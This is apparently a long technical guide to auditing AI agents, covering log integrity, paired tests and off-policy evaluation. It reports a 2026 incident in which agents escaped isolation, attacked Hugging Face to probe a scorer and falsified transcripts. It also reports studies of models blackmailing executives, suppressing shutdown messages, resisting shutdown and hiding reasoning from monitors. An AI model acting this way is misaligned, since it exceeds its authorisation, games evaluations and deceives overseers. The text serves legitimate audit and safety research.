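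A chain cannot prove that an entry was true when the system wrote it. If the software recorded the wrong date for the photograph, the chain preserves the wrong date. A chain also cannot reveal events that were never recorded in it. To check for those, an auditor needs a second record that someone else keeps. For instance, the shop's payment provider has its own list of refunds, and a refund on that list without a matching tool call in the logs would show that the logs are incomplete.

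### Working from logs after the Hugging Face attack

In July 2026, OpenAI agents working on ExploitGym, a set of hacking exercises, broke into Hugging Face. OpenAI had meant to keep the agents isolated, but about 1,200 of them found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 joined the attack. Two METR staff members and a researcher from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, tried to work out from the records what had happened and why. Their findings are in METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026).

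They spent six days at OpenAI over three visits. They took no payment but used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models. They worked mainly from about 1,300 transcripts of individual agents, including the agents' raw written reasoning, and 1.2 million message board entries, which came to more than 70,000 messages and files. Many transcripts were millions of tokens long.

For most of the first two visits, the investigators had only about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had picked by searching for signs of the intrusion. To find out how much was missing, they drew 100 messages at random from the board and looked for the agents that had written them. Fifteen of the messages concerned Hugging Face, and the investigators could find the agents behind only three of these in the transcripts; OpenAI later found six. OpenAI then provided a much larger set, chosen by a simple search for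 contact with the board. In a fresh sample of 100 messages, the investigators traced 93 to the exact action and believed they had found the agents that wrote six more.

This is the same check as comparing the shop's logs with its payment provider's list, and it changed the investigation. METR concluded that the agents in the final set accounted for well over 95% of the activity on the board. With one untraced message in a sample of 100, up to about 4.7% of all messages could have come from other agents, at 95% confidence, so the sample only just supports a figure of 95%. Many transcripts were also missing short stretches, which reduced the share of activity on record to a little over 90%. Agents had falsified small parts of about 7% of the transcripts, apparently only as tests, and METR could not rule out subtler cases.

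The transcripts had no times for individual actions, so the investigators had to estimate what a timestamp on every call would have recorded. They started from moments when an agent happened to see a clock and assumed an even pace between them. When they hid known times and tried to recover them, the median error was 12 seconds and 99.8% of the estimates were within five minutes. But known times tend to cluster, which made the test easier than the real task. Where they were sparse, estimates could be off by hours, and the worst in the test was off by about nine.

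OpenAI set the dates and agreed a list of seven questions with the investigators. It could remove any non-public information from the report. In return, the investigators could describe the terms of the arrangement and state whether OpenAI had removed anything important without an agreed description. They reported that it had not. Their private report quoted more than 100 passages of raw reasoning, but OpenAI allowed 30 in the public report, which only paraphrases many of the others. METR also admits that it did not want to discourage companies from inviting outsiders in, and that this affected some judgement calls in drafting, though it stands by its conclusions.

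### How the investigators inferred a motive

METR concluded that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the automatic scorer worked, and less to steal answers. To reach this view, the investigators had a model read the transcripts of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour and tag the reason or reasons each one gave.

The model tagged 97 of the agents as interested in the scorer, and 89 as looking for solutions or records of earlier attempts. Many agents received both tags, so the counts are little evidence for one motive over the other. The conclusion depends more on the model's judgement of each agent's main reason, which was the scorer in about 60% of cases and solutions or earlier attempts in about 30%. METR says that the two motives were often hard to tell apart and that it had no time to check the tags carefully.

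The agents' circumstances support the inference better. They had already worked out how to produce the expected answers, but wrongly believed that the scorer would also check how they had obtained them. An agent in that position has little use for stolen answers but much use for information about the scorer, so this kind of case helps distinguish the two goals. The investigators could not test the inference because they had no access to the model behind about 95% of the agents. OpenAI had withdrawn that model even from its own researchers.

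They also had to rely on a model, GPT-5.6 Sol, for most of the reading. It produced well over a thousand pages of analysis, more than three people could check. It overlooked a large amount of data in an early chart, and another time it reported nonexistent differences between two sets of transcripts. Its analysis also tended to reflect the point of view of the agent it described. In one case, an agent had submitted malicious code to Hugging Face under a harmless-sounding label, and the model's summary did not make clear that this was deceptive.

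GPT-5.6 Sol was also the model behind about 5% of the agents involved. METR saw no sign that the model lied in its analysis, but is not confident that it would have noticed a lie. Kirgis and colleagues defend using models to read logs, arguing that looking for one specific behaviour in a log is much easier than acting coherently over thousands of steps. That is a fair point about narrow questions, but the investigators were asking broad ones, about motives and what mattered most, and the model judged those poorly. The investigators also say they could not have done the work in the time available without it.

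An auditor can reduce the risk by using a reader model from a different developer and having people label a random sample of the same runs without seeing the model's answers.

### Written reasoning as evidence

The investigators could tell that many agents knew they were exceeding their task because the agents had written this down. One noted that the user had authorised only the target server. A list of actions alone would not have established that the agents knew. Kirgis and colleagues describe another case, in which OpenAI's model o3 considered doing badly on purpose in a test of its abilities but then answered honestly, so its score was the same as if it had never considered this.

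Such an admission is fairly strong evidence, because it is hard to see why a model would write it if it were untrue. The absence of an admission is much weaker evidence that there was nothing to admit. Chen, Benton and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, gave models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint about the answer. If a model switched to the hinted answer, the hint had very probably influenced it, and an honest account of its reasoning would have included the hint. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in 25% of these cases and DeepSeek R1 in 39%. The questions were short, and a model could use the hint without working anything out in writing. A plan with many steps is harder to carry out without written reasoning, so models may disclose more in long runs than these figures suggest.

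METR searched all its transcripts for agents that considered warning a human and found between three and six, none of which gave a warning. This counts only agents that wrote the thought down, and the hint experiment gives reason to doubt that it includes every agent influenced by such a thought.

How much an auditor can learn from a model's reasoning also depends on how the vendor trained the model. *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation* (Baker, Huizinga and colleagues, 2025) found that penalising a model for thoughts about cheating could teach it to cheat without writing about it. The agents in the Hugging Face attack showed little interest in disguising their reasoning, even though they expected the scorer to read their transcripts. METR suggests this may be because OpenAI tries to avoid training on the reasoning.

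This advantage may not last. In September 2026 OpenAI stated that monitorability (how well a reader can detect misbehaviour from what a model writes) had fallen in GPT-6 Astra. If the refund agent's vendor moves to a new model, the auditor should measure again how many known bad runs a reader can identify from the reasoning, and should not treat fewer admissions of misbehaviour as an improvement in behaviour.

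In the lamp claim, the auditor would have a finding if the agent had written that another request would let the window lapse. If the agent had written that the photograph was too dark, the auditor would still have to check the photograph.

### What EU law requires, and what privacy law limits

Article 12 of the EU AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. The records must help to identify risks and substantial modifications, and support monitoring once the system is in use. Article 19 requires providers, and Article 26 requires deployers, to keep the logs they control for a period that suits the system's purpose, and for at least six months. Other law, particularly data protection law, can set a different period.

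None of these duties applies yet. Under an amendment that came into force in July 2026, they start on 2 December 2027 for the high-risk uses that the Act lists, such as hiring and credit scoring, and on 2 August 2028 for AI in products that EU safety law already covers. Refunds for household goods are not on the list, so these articles probably wouldn't cover the shop. Even where the duties apply, they don't require hash chains, outside storage or the model's written reasoning. A company could comply fully and still have a log that doesn't contain enough evidence to decide a case like the lamp claim. It could also delete the log after six months, when a slow complaint might only just have reached a regulator.

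However, the EU's General Data Protection Regulation requires companies to keep personal data no longer than they need it, and the refund logs contain names, addresses and photographs of people's homes. Nian and colleagues treat privacy as a limit on how an audit may collect and keep evidence. Kirgis and colleagues recommend anonymising logs and restricting who can read them, but photographs of people's living rooms are difficult to anonymise.

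Deletion also causes a problem in a hash chain, because removing an entry breaks every later link. The usual solution is to store the photograph elsewhere and put only its hash in the chain, so that the chain still verifies after the shop deletes the photograph. For short items such as order numbers, the shop has to add a random value before hashing, or anyone could recover the number by trying every possibility. Once the photograph is deleted, however, the auditor can prove that it existed but can't tell whether it was readable.

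The shop could ease the conflict by keeping complete records for a random sample of claims and deleting photographs from the rest early. It would have to draw the sample before anyone knew how the claims would end, and know each claim's chance of being selected. A customer whose claim fell outside the sample would have to complain before the photograph was deleted.

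## Paired tests that change one fact in a case

Even a complete log of the lamp claim records only what the agent did with a borderline photograph on day 27. The customer's complaint depends on whether the agent would have paid if the same photograph had arrived on day 5, which no log can show because it never happened. An auditor can estimate the answer with a paired test, giving the agent two cases that differ in only one fact and comparing what it does in each.

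### Three questions about one refusal

The computer scientist Judea Pearl divides causal questions into association, intervention and counterfactual. *Theoretical Impediments to Machine Learning With Seven Sparks from the Causal Revolution* (2018) presents them as a hierarchy in which a model that can answer questions at one level can also answer questions at lower levels. The notation in the table follows *Generalizing Causal Decision-Making* (2026).

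| Level | Notation | Question at the refund shop |
|---|---|---|
| Association | P(y ∣ x) | Among logged claims, how often does the agent refuse when the photograph came late? |
| Intervention | P(y ∣ do(x)) | If the auditor sets the date to day 5 and runs the agent, how often does it refuse? |
| Counterfactual | P(yₓ ∣ x′, y′) | The photograph came on day 27 and the agent refused. Would it have refused in that run if the photograph had come on day 5? |

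In the last row, x′ and y′ are what actually happened, and yₓ is the outcome if x had held instead. A counterfactual in this strict sense concerns one case. Everything the change doesn't affect stays as it was, including the chance events.

Logs alone can mislead about the effect of an intervention. Customers who write in the last week may also send worse photographs, so the agent could refuse more late claims even if it ignores the date. Setting the date by hand removes this problem but still doesn't answer the counterfactual. *Multi-Level Causal Embeddings* (2026) notes that a question at a higher level cannot in general be reduced to one at a lower level. For language models, the counterfactual is hard to answer because the output depends partly on chance. At each step the model calculates a probability for every possible next token, and a program called a sampler draws one at random,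 so the same claim can end differently on two tries.

Suppose, as a made-up example, that the agent refuses half of all borderline claims regardless of the date. An auditor who runs the lamp claim once with each date will still see a refusal on day 27 and a payment on day 5 a quarter of the time (0.5 × 0.5).

Repeated samples solve most of this. If the agent refuses in 80 of 100 runs dated day 27 and in 20 of 100 dated day 5, changing the date lowers the refusal rate by about 60 percentage points. This answers the question about the intervention and also narrows down the counterfactual. If each of the 100 late runs had a twin with the same random draws and the earlier date, only about 20 of the twins would end in refusal, so at least 60 of the 80 refusals would not have happened with the earlier date. The chance that the date made the difference in the lamp run is therefore between 75% and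 100%. With refusal rates of 60% and 40%, the range would be 33% to 100%, which would not settle the customer's complaint.

### Keeping the random numbers

To get a single answer, one has to keep the random draws themselves. Chatzi, Corvelo Benz and colleagues (2024), in *Counterfactual Token Generation in Large Language Models*, do this by changing the sampler. It gives each possible token t a random number uₜ and picks the token with the highest total:

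next token = the t that maximises log pₜ + uₜ

where pₜ is the model's probability for that token. If the random numbers come from a particular bell-like curve, the Gumbel distribution, each token wins exactly as often as its probability says it should. The sampler stores what it needs to produce the same numbers again, so someone can change an earlier word and continue with the same luck.

Suppose the agent chooses between "ask" and "pay" by adding a random number to the natural log of each option's probability and taking the option with the higher score. On day 27 the probabilities are 60% and 40%, and the random numbers are 0.2 and 0.5. "Ask" scores −0.51 + 0.2 = −0.31 and "pay" scores −0.92 + 0.5 = −0.42, so the agent asks. If the probabilities are reversed on day 5 and the random numbers stay the same, "ask" scores −0.72 and "pay" scores −0.01, so the agent pays. The date therefore changed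 the agent's choice in this run. If the random number for "ask" had been 1.5, the agent would have asked on either date.

Chatzi and colleagues had Llama 3 8B write a story about a Captain Lyra, who finds a golden island and realises that she has sacrificed everyone she loved. They then renamed her Maeve and had the model continue from the first sentence. With new random numbers, the story departed from the original after a few words. When the model reused the original random numbers, the story stayed similar for longer, but the new name changed the ending, and Maeve got her lost love back. In a larger test with 2,000 questions and two models, reusing the random numbers kept the text closer to the original than drawing new ones did.

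The answer still depends on the sampler's design. Many samplers produce the same probabilities but different counterfactuals, and the model provides no basis for deciding which is right. The Gumbel version favours the token chosen in the original run, unless the change makes that token relatively less likely. *Abstract Counterfactuals for Language Model Agents* (2025) notes that these counterfactuals always raise the probability of the observed token, so they may make a changed fact look less important than it is. The method also needs control over the sampler. *Gumbel Counterfactual Generation From Language Models* (2024) infers the random numbers afterwards from the finished text, but this still requires the model's probabilities, which the shop's vendor may not provide.

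Most paired tests of agents are interventions in Pearl's terms, even when people call them counterfactual. Repeated runs show how often the agent acts differently when a fact changes, which is usually enough for an audit of objectives. Only a customer who wants to know whether the agent would have decided her own claim differently needs a counterfactual in Pearl's sense.

### From job applications to online platforms

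Social scientists developed paired tests, which they also call audits, to detect discrimination. According to *Auditing Algorithms* (Sandvig, Hamilton and colleagues, 2014), economists at the US housing department began these audits in the 1970s, and they are distinct from financial audits. In early versions, matched pairs of actors, one white and one from a minority, applied for the same home or job. But two people always differ in more than race, and the actors knew what the researchers were looking for.

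Bertrand and Mullainathan (2004), in *Are Emily and Greg More Employable than Lakisha and Jamal?*, answered over 1,300 job advertisements in Boston and Chicago with nearly 5,000 invented résumés. They usually sent four to each advertisement, two stronger and two weaker. They randomly gave one stronger and one weaker résumé distinctively white names, such as Emily Walsh, and the other two distinctively African American names, such as Lakisha Washington. Employers called back 9.65% of the applicants with white names and 6.45% of those with African American names. The gap was as large as the effect of about eight more years of experience.

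One pair of résumés proves little on its own. Employers treated the two groups equally for about 88% of advertisements, nearly always because they called nobody. They favoured the white names for 8.4% and the African American names for 3.5%. If an employer called Emily but not Lakisha, this could have been chance, or Emily's résumé may have suited the job better. The evidence of discrimination is that, across all the advertisements, employers favoured the white names more than twice as often as the African American names.

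A better résumé raised callbacks by 27% for white names and by only 8% for African American ones, so the effect of one fact can depend on another. At the shop, the date might matter only when the photograph is borderline, and an auditor who changed the date only in cases with clear photographs would miss the effect.

Sandvig and colleagues proposed applying the method to search engines and other online platforms. They argued that reading the source code would rarely be enough, because a program's behaviour depends on the data it receives. They considered using programs that pose as users, known as sock puppets, and paid volunteers who make the requests themselves. Asplund, Eslami and colleagues later used sock puppets with online profiles built to suggest a particular demographic group in *Auditing Race and Gender Discrimination in Online Housing Markets*. A platform audit examines one company,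 which may well resist being audited, whereas a study of landlords estimates how common discrimination is among all of them.

An AI agent is easier to test than an employer because a tester can submit the same claim a hundred times to an agent that keeps no memory between runs. An employer, by contrast, would notice the same résumé under two names.

### Weighing two candidate goals

To separate the two goals that fitted the refund agent's 400 claims, the auditor needs a case in which they recommend different actions.

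In one case, a customer claims for a $140 lamp and sends a clear photograph of its cracked base. An agent that aims to apply the policy pays, and so does one that aims to close tickets quickly. The auditor then changes the price to $160, which is above the agent's $150 limit, so the policy now requires the agent to pass the case to staff. If a case passed to staff counts as open until they decide it, an agent that aims to close tickets quickly has a reason to ask for another photograph, which pauses the ticket's timer, or to split the payment into $150 and $10 to stay within the limit.

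Before running the test, the auditor writes down what each goal predicts. Goal A, applying the policy, predicts that the agent will escalate in 90% of the altered cases, allowing for some misread prices. Goal B, closing tickets quickly, predicts 30%. In ten runs of the altered case, the agent escalates six times. (These numbers are made up.) The probability of a particular sequence with six escalations is

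- under goal A: 0.9⁶ × 0.1⁴ ≈ 0.000053
- under goal B: 0.3⁶ × 0.7⁴ ≈ 0.000175

The result favours B by 0.000175 / 0.000053, or about 3.3 to 1, even though six is halfway between the nine escalations expected under A and the three expected under B. Each escalation favours A by only 3 to 1 (0.9/0.3), while each failure to escalate favours B by 7 to 1 (0.7/0.1), because such failures are rare under A.

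A ratio of 3.3 to 1 is weak evidence. If the auditor had thought A four times as likely as B beforehand, A would still be slightly more likely. One more escalation would have reversed the result to 6.4 to 1 in favour of A. The result depends just as much on the predictions. If the prediction under A had been 80% instead of 90%, the same six escalations would have favoured A by 2.4 to 1. An auditor who chose the predictions after seeing the result could reach either conclusion.

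An auditor can get defensible predictions by instructing copies of the agent to pursue each goal and counting how often they escalate. An agent that learned a goal in training may behave differently from one instructed to pursue it, so the auditor should repeat the calculation over a range of predictions and report whether the result changes.

The auditor also needs results from the unaltered case. If the agent escalated six times in ten at $140 too, the limit did not affect how often it escalated.

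### Experiments that vary goals and threats

Anthropic's study of agentic misalignment, published in June 2025, is the best-known use of this approach on agents. Its researchers varied whether the agent's goal conflicted with the company's plans and whether the agent faced replacement. *TrustMI* (Lasnier, Froger and colleagues, 2026) also uses the study's scenarios and describes how they work. Emails reveal that the model is about to be replaced or restricted, and the test records whether it blackmails an executive, leaks confidential documents or cancels an emergency alert. Anthropic's follow-up, *Teaching Claude why*, reports that Claude Opus 4 resorted to blackmail up to 96% of the time, and that every Claude model since Haiku 4.5 has a perfect score.

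That score is weaker evidence than it seems. Willison (2025) quotes the system card for Haiku 4.5, where Anthropic withheld the full results on such scenarios because the model had often written that it was being tested.

The UK AI Security Institute ran a much larger experiment, reported in *Propensity Inference* (Järviniemi, Makins and colleagues, 2026). The researchers registered their questions in advance and collected 628,653 samples from 23 models in 11 settings, some adapted from Anthropic's. They looked for "unsanctioned" behaviour, in which a model acts on its own against norms or human intentions. In one setting, an assistant that sorts a chief executive's messages could suppress a message that recommended discontinuing the AI.

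They varied 12 factors. Six were strategic, meaning they should matter to a system pursuing an aim. These included a goal conflict, a threat to the AI and the chance of getting caught. The other six included the date, the amount of irrelevant material and instructions about how independently to act. Each factor varied at random, independently of the others, so every sample contributed to every comparison. An auditor of the refund agent could do the same with price, date and the customer's tone. With two values for each, 80 runs would be enough to compare 40 runs against 40 on every fact, while three separate tests of that size would take 240 runs.

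The analysis assumes that each factor shifts the odds of unsanctioned behaviour by a constant multiple:

P(unsanctioned) = 1 / (1 + exp(−b − c₁ − … − c₁₂))

Here b is the starting level for a given model and setting, and each c is the contribution of one factor's value. If a factor doubles the odds, a rate of 1% becomes about 2%, and a rate of 33% becomes 50%.

Stated goals and goal conflicts had some of the largest effects. When either had a clear effect in a particular model and setting, it made unsanctioned behaviour more common 92% of the time. Threats to the AI had less consistent effects. Together, strategic factors explained about as much of the behaviour as the other factors. Their share did not clearly rise or fall with capability, though more capable models tended to be more sensitive to goal conflict.

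It made little difference to the models' behaviour whether the unsanctioned act would achieve anything. Of the factors tested, this one is closest to Kenton and colleagues' definition of an agent as something that would act differently if its actions had different effects. Järviniemi and colleagues take the result as some evidence that the models were not strongly driven by consequences. They add that the cues for this factor were subtler than those for threats and conflicts, so the models may have missed them.

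Newer models still behaved this way in some samples. Haiku 4.5 acted without authorization in 22% of its samples, Opus 4.5 in 6% and GPT-5.2 in 4%. These percentages can't be used to rank the models, because the researchers took more samples in some settings than in others. They also don't contradict Anthropic's perfect score, since most of the acts were much milder than blackmail.

The transcripts also show that a clear difference can have an innocent explanation. In one setting, a user asked for an urgent email opposing a purchase of computer chips. The Claude 4.5 models almost always sent it when there was no goal conflict, but often did not send it when there was one. Many of them had first asked the user for clarification, which is a sensible response to a disputed decision.

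### When a difference is good evidence

A paired test is informative only if the auditor changed what they meant to change. At the shop, raising the price to $160 takes the claim over the limit, but it also gives the agent more reason to suspect fraud. A control pair helps separate these explanations. If moving from $120 to $140 makes no difference but moving from $140 to $160 does, the limit is the better explanation. Bertrand and Mullainathan similarly worried that the names they used suggested social class as well as race. They checked the education of mothers who had given their children each name and found that it had little relationship with callbacks.

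Some changes have side effects that are harder to see. Järviniemi and colleagues found that adding a goal conflict could also make the Claude 4.5 models more likely to write that they were being tested. A model may also respond to a change that should not matter, as Captain Maeve shows. An auditor should therefore include several irrelevant changes, such as changing the customer's name or the colour of the lamp, and treat the differences they produce as background noise.

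The agent also has to notice the change. Bertrand and Mullainathan asked people in public places which race they associated with each name, and dropped names such as Maurice and Jerome, which are common among African Americans but which many people do not recognise as African American names. In the refund test, the auditor can check in the log whether the agent looked up the price.

The altered case has to be one that could occur. If the auditor moves the first photograph to day 5 but leaves in the customer's sentence "I've had this for nearly four weeks", the agent receives a contradictory claim, and its response is weak evidence of how it handles real claims. For its more recent case studies, Anthropic asks whether a similar set-up could plausibly arise in real use and whether the model made an ordinary mistake.

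Searching for a striking case can also make a fact seem to matter when it doesn't. Suppose that a threat of replacement has no effect, and that an agent misbehaves in 5% of runs with or without one. A tester writes 20 versions of the threat and runs each 20 times. There is about a 79% chance that at least one version will show misbehaviour in three or more of its runs (at least 15%). If the tester keeps that version, removes the threat and runs it again, the rate will probably fall back towards 5%, and the threat will appear to have tripled the rate. Järviniemi and colleagues call this circular analysis. They had to adjust their settings to see any unsanctioned behaviour, but they did this on randomly chosen combinations of factors and models. A tester who has already picked a striking case can run both versions again and count only the new runs.

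The hardest part is thinking of the right rival goals. In the refund test, six escalations in ten favoured B over A, but the chance of exactly six was only 3.7% under B and 1.1% under A. Under a third goal that predicted a 60% escalation rate, it would have been 25%. For example, the agent might aim to avoid complaints and escalate only when the customer sounds annoyed. The calculation compares only the goals the auditor supplies, but a result that fits all of them badly is a sign that one is missing.

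Experiments on shutdown raise the same problem. Schlatter and colleagues (2025) told models, partway through a series of questions, that asking for the next one would shut them down, and counted a model as resisting if it managed to keep answering. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) argues that most of the results for twelve of the models might well count against widespread resistance. Järviniemi and colleagues point out that even a low rate of resistance has two possible explanations. The model may care little about its own survival, or it may avoid interfering with any process that people have set up. A tester could separate these explanations by varying whether interfering would save the model.

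### Planting test cases in a live service

Field experiments deceive people and, as Sandvig and colleagues write, waste the time even of innocent participants, who have not consented. Researchers accept this when the question is important enough. In 2001, a business professor at Columbia University who wanted to study customer service wrote to New York restaurants, falsely claiming that they had given him food poisoning. The dean called the project an egregious error of judgement, and the owners of two dozen restaurants sued.

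Testing with programs can carry more legal risk than testing with people. In 2014, Sandvig and colleagues thought that sock puppets, which are programs posing as users, risked breaking platforms' terms of service and the US Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, which forbids unauthorised access to computers. They expected fewer problems with paid human testers doing the same things by hand. Their assessment is more than a decade old and concerns outsiders who test without permission.

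An auditor hired by the shop has its permission to run tests, but the vendor, the payment provider and the carrier have their own terms. Planted claims can also take up staff time if the agent escalates them, or move real money and distort the accounts if it pays them. Ten planted claims in a week with 400 claims would make up 2.5% of the agent's work, enough to affect the figures the shop uses to monitor it. The auditor can limit the damage by giving a list of the planted claims to someone outside the refund team, so that the shop can reverse the payments and correct its figures afterwards. Staff can know that tests take place without knowing which claims are tests.

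Changing a fact in a real customer's claim is much harder to justify, because she could lose her refund. The auditor should make the change in a copy of the claim, with payments switched off and her name and address replaced. But an agent that detects the disconnected payment system may infer that the claim is a test.

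## Estimating how a changed agent would behave from logs alone

Suppose the refund agent's vendor offers a new version that passes more claims to staff. Before any customer uses it, the shop wants to know how often it would fail, but all the shop's logs come from the current agent. Statisticians call this problem off-policy evaluation because the logs come from a different policy than the one being evaluated. A policy is a rule that gives the probability of each action in each situation.

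For some systems, stored data are enough to test a change. *Counterfactual Reasoning and Learning Systems* (Bottou, Peters and colleagues, 2012) gives the example of an image classifier. One can run a new classifier on old labelled pictures and count its mistakes, because the right label doesn't depend on the classifier's answer. At the shop, what happens next does depend on the agent, so if the current agent paid a claim, the log can't show what staff would have done with it.

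### Weighting the logged cases

Importance weighting uses the cases in which the current agent happened to do what the new one might have done. It counts each case according to how much more or less likely the new agent was to take the logged action:

estimated failure rate = (1/n) Σ wᵢyᵢ, where wᵢ = p_new(aᵢ | xᵢ) / p_old(aᵢ | xᵢ)

Here n is the number of logged cases, xᵢ is everything the agent saw in case i, and aᵢ is what it did. The outcome yᵢ is 1 if the case failed and 0 if it didn't.

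In a made-up example, a shop's current agent refunds a claim with probability 0.9 and escalates it to staff with probability 0.1, while the new version does each with probability 0.5. A case fails if the shop pays an invalid claim or leaves a valid one unpaid for two weeks.

| | Refunded | Escalated | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logged cases | 900 | 100 | 1,000 |
| Failures | 36 | 10 | 46 |
| Weight | 0.5 / 0.9 ≈ 0.56 | 0.5 / 0.1 = 5 | |
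| Weighted failures | 20 | 50 | 70 |

The current agent fails in 4.6% of cases, and the estimate for the new one is 7%. But only ten escalated cases account for 50 of the 70 weighted failures. If three more escalated cases had failed, the estimate would have been 8.5%.

The mean squared weight measures how much the weighting reduces precision. Here it is 0.9 × 0.56² + 0.1 × 5² ≈ 2.78, so the 1,000 cases give about as precise an estimate as roughly 1,000 / 2.78 = 360 cases from the new agent itself. Angell and colleagues used the same kind of weight to estimate the probability of harmful answers, but they could choose which altered model to sample from, whereas the shop's auditor has to use the current agent's existing logs.

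### When the weights give the right answer

For every logged action, the auditor needs to know the probability that the current agent would take it and the probability that the changed agent would. If the changed agent would escalate 50% of the time and the current agent escalates 10% of the time, the correct weight for escalated cases is 5. If the current agent escalated only 5% of the time, the correct weight would be 10.

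The logs also need to cover the situations the new agent would meet and the actions it would take. If the current agent never offers store credit, reweighting its logs cannot provide evidence about what happens when an agent does.

Finally, the log must include anything that influences both the action and the outcome. Bottou and colleagues illustrate this with two treatments for kidney stones. Open surgery succeeded in 78% of 350 patients, and a less invasive procedure in 83% of another 350. But surgery succeeded more often for both small stones (93% against 87%) and large ones (73% against 69%). Doctors had mostly given the less invasive procedure to patients with small stones, who were more likely to recover with either treatment. The shop would have a similar problem if staff pulled out claims that looked suspicious and the log recorded these as the agent's own escalations. Escalation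 would then appear to cause worse outcomes than it actually did.

A random choice avoids this problem because it doesn't depend on how hard the case is. An agent's sampler draws at random, so the auditor can rule out a hidden cause if the log contains everything the agent saw and nobody overrode its choices.

Even then, the estimate assumes that nothing else changes. The new version would send five times as many claims to staff, who might then take longer to handle each one. Bottou and colleagues make a similar assumption about advertisers and users, and recommend tracking other measures that would reveal a reaction.

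### A test on 22 million search pages

Bottou and colleagues' work on Microsoft's search engine Bing is the classic industrial case. An advertisement had to reach a minimum score to appear prominently above the search results, and the engineers wanted to know how other minimums would change the results. On each page, they multiplied the minimum by a random number that averaged 1 and fell between 0.52 and 1.74 in 95% of cases. They collected 22 million pages over five weeks, then reweighted them to estimate the number of prominent ads, clicks and revenue under different minimums.

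They checked the estimates against a second group of pages, where they had actually lowered the minimum by about 18%, and the measurements matched closely. The randomisation slightly increased the number of prominent ads but had no significant effect on clicks or revenue. The conditions were unusually good, because each page used one random number, drawn from a distribution the engineers had chosen themselves, and the sample was huge.

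They also worked out what to report when coverage is poor. They discard cases whose weights exceed a limit, then assume the best and the worst about what the discarded and missing cases would have shown. For a failure rate, this gives

weighted rate ≤ true rate ≤ weighted rate + (1 − average weight)

With full coverage, the weights average 1 and the two bounds meet. Suppose instead that the shop's new agent would offer store credit in 20% of cases, something the current agent never does. The weights then average 0.8. If the weighted failures come to 5%, the true rate lies between 5% and 25%, before allowing for chance. Another year of logs from the current agent would reduce the chance error, but narrowing the gap of 20 percentage points would require a different way of collecting data. Bottou and colleagues therefore report the two kinds of uncertainty separately.

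### Why long runs defeat the weights

Now suppose a run covers a backlog of claims, and the auditor wants to know how often staff fail to clear everything the agent sent them that day. Whether they fail depends on all the agent's choices together, so the weight of a run is the product of the weights of its choices. If the probabilities are the same at every step, the mean squared weight of a run is 2.78 raised to the number of choices.

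| Choices in a run | Mean squared weight | What a million logged runs are worth |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.78 | 360,000 runs |
| 5 | about 165 | 6,000 runs |
| 20 | about 750 million | 0.001 of a run |

This is because the two agents' runs hardly overlap. Over 20 choices, the new agent would escalate ten or more times in 59% of its runs, while the current agent does so in about seven runs per million. A typical logged run, with 18 refunds and two escalations, has a weight of about 0.0006. A run with ten of each has a weight of about 27,000. An auditor with 10,000 logged runs would probably have no such runs, and the estimate would be far too low, with no obvious sign of error.

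### Remedies and what they cost

One remedy is to weight each event in a run only by the choices made up to that point. If the agent wrongly pays the third claim, the weight includes three choices and ignores the other 17. This helps with early events but not with late ones. *Using Options and Covariance Testing for Long Horizon Off-Policy Policy Evaluation* (2017) proves that the squared error can still grow as fast as 2 to the power of the number of steps. Liu, Bacon and Brunskill (2019), in *Understanding the Curse of Horizon in Off-Policy Evaluation via Conditional Importance Sampling*, found that weighting by step does not always reduce the variance, and gave conditions under which it does.

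Dividing by the sum of the weights instead of the number of runs keeps an estimated failure rate between zero and one. But the estimate may then depend mostly on a single run with a very large weight, and the 2017 paper shows that the number of runs needed can still grow exponentially.

Instead of using weights, the auditor can fit an outcome model to the logs. The model predicts failure from the situation and the action, and the auditor averages its predictions over what the new agent would do. This works for long runs, but where the new agent does something rare in the logs, the predictions rest on little data, and the estimate doesn't show how wrong they are.

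A doubly robust estimate combines the two. It starts from the outcome model's prediction and uses weighted cases to correct its errors:

estimate = average prediction for the new agent + (1/n) Σ wᵢ(yᵢ − ĝᵢ)

where ĝᵢ is the model's prediction for logged case i. In the single-choice example, suppose the model predicts a 5% failure rate for both actions. It expects 45 failures among the refunds, where there were 36, and five among the escalations, where there were ten. The correction is (−9 × 0.56 + 5 × 5) / 1,000, or 2 percentage points, which brings the estimate to the same 7% as before. With enough data, the method is right if either the model or the weights are right. When nearly all the weights are close to zero, however, the correction disappears and the auditor is left with the outcome model's errors. Xiang, Zhang and Cai (2026), in *OTROPE*, prove this and add that a rare huge weight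 can make the estimate swing wildly.

The most effective way to avoid the product is to weight situations instead of runs. *Breaking the Curse of Horizon* (2018) compares how often each agent reaches a given situation by any route. If the new agent has a staff queue of 30 claims twice as often as the current one, every logged moment with a queue of 30 counts double, even late in a long run. The auditor must therefore estimate, without running the new agent, how often it would reach each situation. The paper calls this its key challenge. The description of a situation must also include everything that affects what happens next. If staff work more slowly on Fridays, for example, it must include the day of the week as well as the queue length.

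### A few extra trials where the logs are thin

No reweighting fills a gap in coverage, so *Adaptive Probe Design for Auditing AI Agents* adds a small number of new trials, or probes, to the logs. It measures the mismatch between the data and the agent under study as

Ψ = Σ d(s, a)² / q(s, a)

where d(s, a) is how often the new agent would be in situation s and take action a, and q(s, a) is how often this pair appears in the logs and probes combined. This is the mean squared weight again, applied to situations. It equals 1 for a perfect match and becomes infinite if the data lack anything the new agent does.

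In the refund example with one choice, Ψ is 0.5²/0.9 + 0.5²/0.1 ≈ 2.78. Suppose the auditor can run 200 trials. Running the new agent in all of them would add about 100 refunds and 100 escalations and reduce Ψ to 1.8. Escalating all 200 claims would reduce it to 1.33, because the logs already contain plenty of refunds. The best probe can therefore behave differently from the agent under study.

In a longer task, a probe has to reach the situation the auditor wants through a series of actions. The method first estimates from the logs how the environment responds to each action and which situations the new agent would reach. It then finds the probe policy that would reduce Ψ most, counting only situations that some policy could reach. It runs the trials in three equal batches, updating its estimates and designing the next batch between rounds.

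The first test was a grid of 15 squares, where the logged agent wandered near the start and the new one headed for a goal behind a wall. The new agent's true average score was 3.0. With 100 logged runs alone, the typical error was also about 3.0, so the estimate was useless. Five designed probes reduced the error to 0.3, compared with 0.9 for five runs of the new agent itself. With 50 or more trials, the two approaches did about equally well.

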